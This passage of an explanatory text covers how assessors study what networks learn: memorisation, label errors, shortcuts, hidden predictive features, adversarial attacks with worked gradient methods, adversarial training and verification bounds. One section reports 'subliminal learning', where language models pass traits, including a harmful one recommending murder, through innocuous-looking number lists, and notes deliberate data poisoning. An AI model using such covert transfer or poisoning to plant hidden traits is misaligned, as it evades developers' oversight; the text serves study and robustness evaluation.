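Memorising such examples helps with new images. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32 per cent from ImageNet and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. To find out why, they measured each training example's influence, which is how much its presence in the training set raises the probability of a right answer on a particular test image. On ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised that probability by at least 15 percentage points for a test image of the same class.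 The pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in such pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72 to 45 per cent.

The two images in a pair usually look alike, and influences above 40 points almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. A right answer on a memorised image may therefore be evidence about a few very similar images but little evidence about the rest of the class. If near-duplicates are split between the training and held-out sets, the held-out score partly measures memory.

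Leave-out scores can also mislead. Like other retraining tests, they describe the training procedure rather than the particular network in use. They can also miss memorisation of near-duplicates. If the training set contains two near-identical photographs, most networks trained without one are still trained on the other, so both can score low even though the networks memorise them.

Faster versions of the check can miss almost all the examples that the full version finds. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on the subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 examples above 0.25 instead of 18,099, because most of the memorising had already happened in the earlier layers.

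### Wrong labels

A rare example with the right label and an ordinary one with the wrong label can both have high memorisation scores, so a person has to check which is which. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports such a check of ten well-known datasets, mostly of their test sets. Developers often label training and test examples in the same way, so the training sets are likely to contain similar errors.

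For each example, the audit computed class probabilities using a network that had not been trained on that example's label. It flagged the example if another class was much more probable than the given one. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong, and the error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3 per cent. The table covers seven of these datasets.

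| Dataset | Contents | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

Even a low rate of doubtful labels can matter. A network with a 0.50 per cent error rate on MNIST, like the one Bazinet and colleagues tested, makes 50 errors on 10,000 images. Since 15 of the labels are doubtful, up to 15 of those errors may be correct answers.

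Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet networks on the full test set, but it did change their ranking on the 1,428 images for which most workers agreed on a different label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if such images made up about 9 per cent of the test set instead of 2.9 per cent.

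The larger networks may have learned the labellers' habitual mistakes, although Northcutt and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The comparison may also favour the two ResNets, because a ResNet-50 flagged the images and suggested the new labels.

An audit like this takes little labour. For ImageNet, five workers checked each of the 5,440 flagged images for about five seconds apiece, which comes to roughly 38 hours of work. But it misses many labelling problems. Experts who spent about 67 seconds on each image found problems with 16 per cent of a sample of unflagged labels, which would bring the total for ImageNet close to 20 per cent. In most of these cases the given label and another one both applied, and only 3.2 per cent of the sampled images had a clearly better label.

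Fitting wrong labels can also change a network's answers on other inputs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained a network to tell black images (pixel value −1) from white ones (+1), with slight pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. Once the network fitted 99.9 per cent of the training labels, changing pixel values by 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on the same task. After one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was also robust.

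### Shortcuts

Even when every label is right, the examples do not determine which part of an image the network uses. A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the label in the collected data but not where the network is used. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner, and pneumonia appears in 90 per cent of the portable images and 10 per cent of the others. A network that detects only the type of scanner, and predicts pneumonia for every portable image, is right on 90 per cent of the images, including held-out images from the same hospital. At a hospital that uses only portable scanners and where 20 per cent of patients have pneumonia, it is right on 20 per cent.

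A careful reader of the X-rays might notice both cues, the scanner and the lungs, but could not tell which one the network uses. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) used artificial images to study which of two cues a network learns to use. Each image had two channels, which are separate grids of pixel values, like the red and green in a colour image. Each channel contained noise and a pattern that was added for one class and subtracted for the other, so either channel was enough to classify the image. The researchers trained networks on these images, then blanked one channel at a time. With many pairs of patterns, a ResNet-18 used only one channel. It tended to use the pattern that untrained networks of the same architecture respond to more strongly.

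In another test they sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five classes and added a channel with such a pattern. The pattern was the simpler cue, since a linear classifier could use it. A plain fully connected network always used the pattern. ResNet-18 and LeNet, an older image network, used it only if it was a kind they respond strongly to. Otherwise these two networks used only the photographs, although this gave lower test accuracy. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a network uses the simplest or most accurate cue.

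One way to check for shortcuts is to blank out a suspected cue. Another is to put the cue for one class into images of another and see whether the model's answers change to match the cue. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar when they shifted the recorded time of day in hospital records. These checks need no retraining, but someone has to suspect the cue first and be able to edit it.

A blank area may be unlike anything in the training set, which alone could lower accuracy, so blanking can wrongly suggest a shortcut. It can also miss a shortcut if the network can classify by either cue. Accuracy then stays high when one cue is missing, but a misleading cue could still change the answer, which swapping would reveal.

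### Predictive patterns that people do not see

People can only swap cues that they can see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image datasets contain many cues that people cannot see, and that these help to explain adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function f that maps an image to a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after the most damaging change to each image within the perturbation set. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, if the average is 0.3 and an attack can lower it by 0.5, it falls to −0.2 and the feature tends to point to the wrong class.

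To show that non-robust features are useful on their own, they carried out a relabelling experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target class for each training image. In one version the target was random. In the other it followed a fixed rule, for example that every dog becomes a frog.
3. They searched for a small change to each image that made the classifier answer with the target class. The largest change allowed, if spread evenly, alters each colour value by only about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.
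4. They labelled the changed image with the target class. A person still sees a dog, now with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
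| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is more striking, because a network that learned to go by the visible animal would answer "frog" for every dog in the test set and score close to zero. To reach 43.7 per cent, the network must have learned patterns that the tiny changes share with ordinary pictures of the target class. A person who looked through this training set would have predicted a very different function.

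### Replies to the relabelling experiment

One possible explanation was that the changes had added faint traces of visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With the random targets, the classifier reached 23.5 per cent on the test set, so robust features explain part of that result. With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8 per cent, which is below chance, and Goh found no evidence of leakage.

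Nakkiran showed that the outcome depends on how one searches for the changes. He looked for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data. These fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, against 52.1 per cent for ordinary adversarial changes. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5 per cent on the true labels and 75.9 per cent on the shifted ones, as a person reading the data would expect. Some adversarial examples therefore come from quirks of a single network and contain no generally useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed otherwise, and that removing such quirks would still leave the useful non-robust features.

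Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that a network can learn from wrong labels without changing the images. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1 per cent test accuracy, used it to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels scored 49.7 per cent on the test set. He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels scored 91 per cent on handwritten digits.

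Wallace thinks the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues agree that information passes from one network to the other, but think it consists of useful features. For example, a classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog". A network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

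Later work disagreed about how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concluded that they are useful for prediction and not just a result of overfitting. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found them largely useless for self-supervised networks, which learn from data without labels. It compared them to shortcuts specific to one way of training, though an ordinary classifier can still depend on them.

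The relabelling experiment requires one search per training image and one more training run. A high score shows that the data contain hidden patterns that a network can learn, but not how far the original network relies on them.

### Behaviour learned from unrelated data

Wallace's clothing pictures have a counterpart in language models. Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

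In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used the original code to repeat the experiment on models with public weights. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers between 0 and 999. From 30,000 replies, they discarded any that were not plain lists of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a student on these lists, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction. They fine-tuned a control student on lists from a model that had never received the instruction. They then asked both students for their favourite animal.

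In the original experiment, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time and the control 12 per cent, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026). The reproduction confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. With Trump as the target, the student named him in about 78 per cent of replies, against 0.06 per cent for the control. But the student named some animals, including elephants and dogs, less often after training on the lists for those animals. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

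Reading the numbers would not have revealed any of this. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a panda-loving teacher from the control lists. Given one list of each kind, it would correctly identify the panda-loving teacher's list about 53 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The Decoder reports that AI classifiers could not reliably detect the hidden traits in the original experiment either.

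Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Live Science describes a student model that recommended murder to a user who complained about their husband. People can also poison training data on purpose, using examples that may look harmless.

### When the effect disappears

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The rank of the add-on determines how many weights it has. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is strongest at an intermediate rank and weakens at lower and higher ones. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and did not appear at any rank for dolphins. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

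The result also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question. At rank 32, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of replies when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without that prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent, close to the 8.9 per cent before training. An assessor who tests with a different prompt could therefore miss the trait.

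More recent results contradict the claim that the effect occurs only with LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They also tested whether the teacher and student must start from the same model, as earlier work had suggested. For each teacher-student combination, they counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

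| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is usually much weaker without one. It can still be strong, with increases of up to 61.1 points between Pythia models that had different initial weights and data order.

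Researchers only partly understand how the numbers carry the trait, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several competing explanations. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in its replies. These draws preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. In some models, then, much of the signal is in simple frequencies, though nobody could tell from those frequencies that they stand for an animal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that the signal in Qwen was concentrated, with five tokens accounting on average for about 67 per cent of the measured difference between an owl-loving teacher and a neutral one.

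Models can also pass on traits through data other than numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring a positive attitude toward the United Kingdom or Stalin between different model families through normal-looking text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a student model can even pick up a trait from the scores a judge model gives its answers, though only for some combinations of trait and student.

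### Influence estimates

When an assessor can't tell from the content of the training data what a network learned, they can estimate how each example affects a chosen behaviour. Feldman and Zhang did this by retraining thousands of networks. Another method needs less computation because it takes one trained model and calculates how a small training step on each example would change the behaviour.

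Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, applied this method to numbers from a random number generator instead of a teacher. They trained a model on all the numbers and estimated how each one pushed its answer towards or away from a target animal, such as the elephant. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but excluded selected numbers, such as those that pushed away from elephants, from the training signal. This changed which animal the model named as its favourite.

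These numbers were random, so a reader could find no message in them. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even when only the seed and data order changed in training. An influence estimate for one model may therefore be wrong for another. The assessor also has to choose the behaviour in advance, so estimates of what influences a model's favourite animal would not uncover harmful advice.

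The method that needs less computation is only an approximation, and Feldman and Zhang's failed attempt to save time by retraining the last layer is a reason for caution. An assessor can check an estimate by retraining the model without the suspect examples. The assessor then needs to compare the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random, because removing any data can change a model's behaviour.

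## Searching near an input for a changed answer

The training examples do not determine how a network answers slightly altered versions of an image. An assessor can find out by running an attack, which searches the perturbation set for an adversarial example. Attacks on ordinary networks nearly always succeed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that classifies 94.78 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0 per cent when an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

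### Wrong answers close to right ones

In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that classifiers that detect malware in PDF files were easy to evade. They started with a file that the classifier flagged and changed its features step by step to lower the score for "malicious", while keeping the result within a set distance of the original.

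Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks that classify images. For an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces the answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel still in its normal range. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for class l. They found an adversarial example very close to every image they tried, on every network.

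One of their digit classifiers had an error rate of 1.54 per cent on the MNIST test set and made no errors on the training set. Adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3 per cent of the images.

A network can be highly accurate and still fail on inputs close to those it classifies correctly, because ordinary variation almost never produces the particular combination of pixel changes that an attack uses. Szegedy and colleagues compare adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which make up a negligible share of the number line but lie close to every point on it. The comparison is inexact because a network's scores change gradually, so every image with a positive margin has at least a small neighbourhood in which the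 answer stays the same.

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. Changes designed for one network fooled the other on 5.9 per cent of images, and on 43 per cent when they enlarged the changes to size 0.1. Random noise of that size fooled it on 2.7 per cent. Biggio and colleagues suggest that attackers who cannot see a network's weights can exploit this by training a substitute on the labels the network gives and then attacking the substitute.

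### How to run the search

1. Choose the perturbation set. For images, it usually contains every change up to a fixed ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size. Other inputs have their own limits, and Biggio and colleagues note that removing content from a malicious PDF file is not feasible. A network can resist one kind of change and fail on another, so the testing tool in *Auto-ART* (2026) uses several measures of size.
2. Choose the search. It can look for any wrong answer or for a particular one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that a particular wrong answer takes a somewhat larger change, but that the extra amount shrinks as images get larger.
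3. Run the search on the network as used. If the system compresses or cleans up images before classifying them, the attack has to go through those steps too.
4. Report the accuracy under attack, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the search finds no adversarial example.

If a network is right on 90 per cent of the test images and the attack succeeds on 40 per cent of those, the accuracy under attack is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. This is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no adversarial example exists, because a better search might find adversarial examples that this attack missed. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, so if the same network has a certified accuracy of 30 per cent, its true robust accuracy is between 30 and 54 per cent.

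### Following the gradient

Most attacks use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss J rises as each input value rises. The loss is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. Training calculates gradients to adjust the weights, and the same calculation works for the input. For a small change η to an image of n values,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ,

where g₁ to gₙ are the components of the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each η can be anything from −ε to ε, whatever the others are. Each term is largest when η equals ε for a positive g and −ε for a negative one. The best single step is therefore

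η = ε · sign(g).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, changing pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. If the limit is instead on the ℓ2 size of the whole change, the best step is along the gradient itself.

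For a linear score, w·x + b, the approximation is exact. Take a colour image of 3,072 values, scaled from 0 to 1, and weights with an average absolute size of 0.01. A shift of 8/255 in every value, always in the direction of the weight's sign, moves the score by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

That is enough to change the answer if the original score was 0.5 and the boundary is at 0. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. If all the weights are also equal in size, the score typically moves by only about 0.017, or 55 times less.

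In a real network, the gradient changes as ReLUs switch on and off. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(g⁽ᵗ⁾) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the image back into the perturbation set if it has left. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, ε is 8 and α is 2. After four upward steps the value is 108. A fifth would make it 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The projection also keeps values between 0 and 255. Biggio and colleagues had already combined steps and projections in their attack on malware detectors.

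The search can stop at a point where no small step helps, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the set. Assessors therefore repeat it from several random starting points. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses 50 steps of size ε/4 and five restarts.

### Small changes that add up

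Researchers do not agree on why networks are so fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues think the main cause is that many small changes add up, as in the linear example. Designers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and these networks respond to small changes in the input much as linear classifiers do. This would explain why a single step, which takes little computation, works so well and why random noise does so little harm. Linear classifiers are fragile too. One that tells 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on ordinary images and 99 per cent on images altered by the one-step method.

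Salvatore and colleagues object that if networks were linear around an image, repeated steps would be no better than one, whereas in practice they are much better. How much small pixel changes add up also depends on the size of the weights. An image with four times as many pixels would be no easier to attack if the network gave each pixel a quarter of the weight. The linear account explains how small changes can add up, but not why training produces weights that allow this. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a deep network could represent a function that resists these changes, and point out that ordinary training does not require one.

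### The geometry of many dimensions

Another explanation is that adversarial examples are unavoidable in spaces with many dimensions. In a cube of many dimensions, nearly every point is close to any region that fills at least half of the volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss a theorem based on this fact. Suppose a classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube. Then an input drawn at random from that class is either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of a different answer, with a probability of at least

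1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. For a class that is spread evenly, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3 per cent. That distance is small, since a shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of 1.74.

Real images are spread unevenly through the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted boxes around photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed. At 32 by 32 pixels, a typical class took up about 1 part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. This makes U so large that the formula gives a probability below zero, so the theorem implies nothing. If classes are that compact and far enough apart, a robust classifier can exist. The changes that fool networks do not fool people, which is further evidence against inevitability.

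The number of dimensions may still matter in practice. In the same study, the researchers trained networks on the same pictures at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool the most robust network on 90 per cent of images. This fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures between the lowest and highest resolutions. But the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total ℓ2 size of the change rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. Larger images are therefore easier to attack only if the limit applies per value rather than to the total. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), geometry alone probably does not explain practical cases.

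Salvatore and colleagues propose a different geometric cause. They collected images that a network assigns to a class with over 90 per cent confidence and estimated how many directions these images vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary substantially in only about 10. If each class fills nearly the whole space, every image is close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had class regions with fewer dimensions.

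However, this evidence is partly circular. The researchers obtained each image by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. In a fragile network, a small change is enough to produce confidence, so the image is still mostly noise, which varies in every direction. A high dimension may therefore be an effect of fragility as well as a cause.

### Features packed together

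In superposition, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates the others. Interference is usually harmless because an ordinary image activates few features at once, but an attack can activate many. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for the target by 0.5.

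Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks whose packing they could control. Gradient search found attacks that closely matched the directions predicted by the theory, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The theory also explains why attacks transfer between networks. When the training data allowed each network to arrange its features differently, 5 per cent of attacks transferred. This rose to 98 per cent when correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

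Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may even be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, more superposition made networks more fragile, and training against attacks reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody can adjust superposition directly in such a network. They also had to estimate superposition indirectly, from how well a second network could separate ResNet18's activity into features.

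The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns was 0.89. When it had ten, the correlation was 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that these results for deep networks are correlations and concern only the final layer.

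These explanations can all be partly right, and they are compatible with the relabelling experiment's idea that networks use predictive patterns people cannot see. But none of them lets an assessor calculate whether a particular image has an adversarial example nearby, so the assessor still has to search for one.

### Failed searches

A search can fail because the network is robust or because the search is poor. In the experiments of Biggio and colleagues, following the gradient sometimes led the search into flat regions far from any real data, where it stalled. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, their basic attack had little success against neural networks but became highly successful when they added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate examples. An assessor who stopped after the basic attack would have judged the networks much safer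 than they were.

Weak attack settings have the same effect. For example, five steps of size 1 cannot reach the edge of a set that allows changes of up to 8. Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network ranged from 60.44 per cent under one attack to 48.10 per cent under another.

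Some defences hide the gradient without making the network more robust. Suppose a system rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. The values 109, 110 and 111 all become 96, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack leaves the image unchanged. Yet raising 110 by 3 gives 113, which rounds to 128, so the network receives a change of 32. An assessor can get around this by leaving out the rounding when calculating gradients, then testing the altered images on the system with the rounding included.

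Developers may also test a defence only against attacks that already exist. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence works against known attacks but later fails against stronger or better-tuned ones.

Several signs suggest that a search has failed:

- A repeated attack succeeds less often than a one-step attack, even though it searches the same set more thoroughly.
- An attack that makes no use of the network's gradients succeeds where the gradient attack fails. *Auto-ART* uses a gap of 0.15 between the two kinds of result as a warning threshold.
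- Random changes turn up adversarial examples that the attack missed.
- The accuracy under attack keeps falling as the assessor adds steps or starting points.
- The accuracy stays high even for huge changes. With an ℓ∞ limit of 128, an attack can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can be right on more than 10 per cent of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes.

Researchers use standard suites of attacks to make results comparable. The most common is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. An image counts as resistant only if all four fail. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank networks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, warns that evaluation errors often make networks look more robust than they are. The leaderboard excludes some kinds of network, such as classifiers with zero gradients.

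Developers can tune a defence to a fixed suite of attacks, much as they can overuse a held-out set. RobustBench therefore treats AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks, which an assessor designs for a particular defence.

### Training against attacks

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training procedure. It aims to solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

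where θ is the set of weights, y is the right label and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner part looks for the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. In practice, the program attacks a batch of images, updates the weights using the altered images with their original labels, and repeats this with the next batch. With a ten-step attack, each update takes 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

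This gives no guarantee, because the program can only approximate the inner maximum. If the attack finds a change with a loss of 0.5 but the worst change in the set has a loss of 3, training treats 0.5 as the worst case. Brau and colleagues explain that the procedure therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and this bound can be low even when the true value is high. Even a perfect inner search would cover only the training images.

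In an early success, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent by training it on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits. However, they tested the network with the same kind of attack they used in training, so the result does not show how it would fare against a stronger one. Two versions of training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent.

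Later tests with repeated attacks confirm that adversarial training helps. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared it with image compression and with AI-based noise removal on three datasets at four resolutions. An adversarially trained network was the most robust in 11 of the 12 cases.

### Current results

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench in July 2026. In the table, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 means each colour value can change by up to 8, and the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 applies to values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column compares the networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture.

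| Dataset and limit | Networks | Mean accuracy on unaltered images | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the ℓ∞ limit was 75.28 per cent accurate under AutoAttack, which is again only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. A network from October 2020 had reached 65.87 per cent. Progress on the leaderboard may have slowed, since its newest CIFAR-10 networks date from 2024.

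The most robust network is right on 93.6 per cent of unaltered images, so AutoAttack turns a right answer into a wrong one on about 18 per cent of the test set. Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifier is right on 99.5 per cent of them, so the most robust network makes nearly 13 times as many errors. Part of that difference comes from architecture, but Bunzel found only two networks on the leaderboard that were more accurate than their ordinarily trained counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

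Lack of data may account for some of the remaining gap. Salvatore and colleagues cite a theoretical result that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning, and the leading networks train on extra images made by generative models. Limited capacity is another possible cause. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition makes networks fragile, a robust network has to give up some of the features it could otherwise represent. Robust classifiers may also be hard to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but no efficient algorithm that relies only on averages over the data can find it.

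## Proving that no change within a set alters the answer

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, and most perturbation sets are far too large to settle the question by testing every input. A verifier is a program that calculates with the whole set at once to find a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, the network gives the same answer for every input in the set.

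Here the margin m is the score of the original answer minus the score of one other class, so it is negative where the other class scores higher. A network with ten classes has nine such margins, and the verifier needs a positive lower bound for each.

### Bounds for a small network

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes, whose margin is

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.2.

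The original input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, where m = 1.5 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.2. The perturbation set contains every change of ℓ∞ size up to 1, so the possible inputs form a square of infinitely many points, with x₁ from 0 to 2 and x₂ from −0.5 to 1.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −0.5 and 3.5, so the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 3.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1.5 and 2.5, so the second ReLU outputs between 0 and 2.5. The worst combination gives

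m ≥ 0 − 2.5 + 1.2 = −1.3.

This bound is true but too low to prove anything, because it combines values that never occur together. The second ReLU outputs 2.5 only at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −0.5. At that point the first ReLU outputs 1.5, and m is 0.2.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how both ReLUs depend on the same inputs. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is guaranteed to lie above or below it. The second ReLU is subtracted, so the verifier needs a line above it. The best one joins the two ends of its range, from 0 at −1.5 to 2.5 at 2.5:

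ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.625(x₁ − x₂) + 0.9375.

The first ReLU needs a line below it. Any line α(x₁ + x₂) will do if the slope α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the bound becomes

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.625(x₁ − x₂) − 0.9375 + 1.2 = 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ + 0.2625.

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −0.5, where it equals −0.55.

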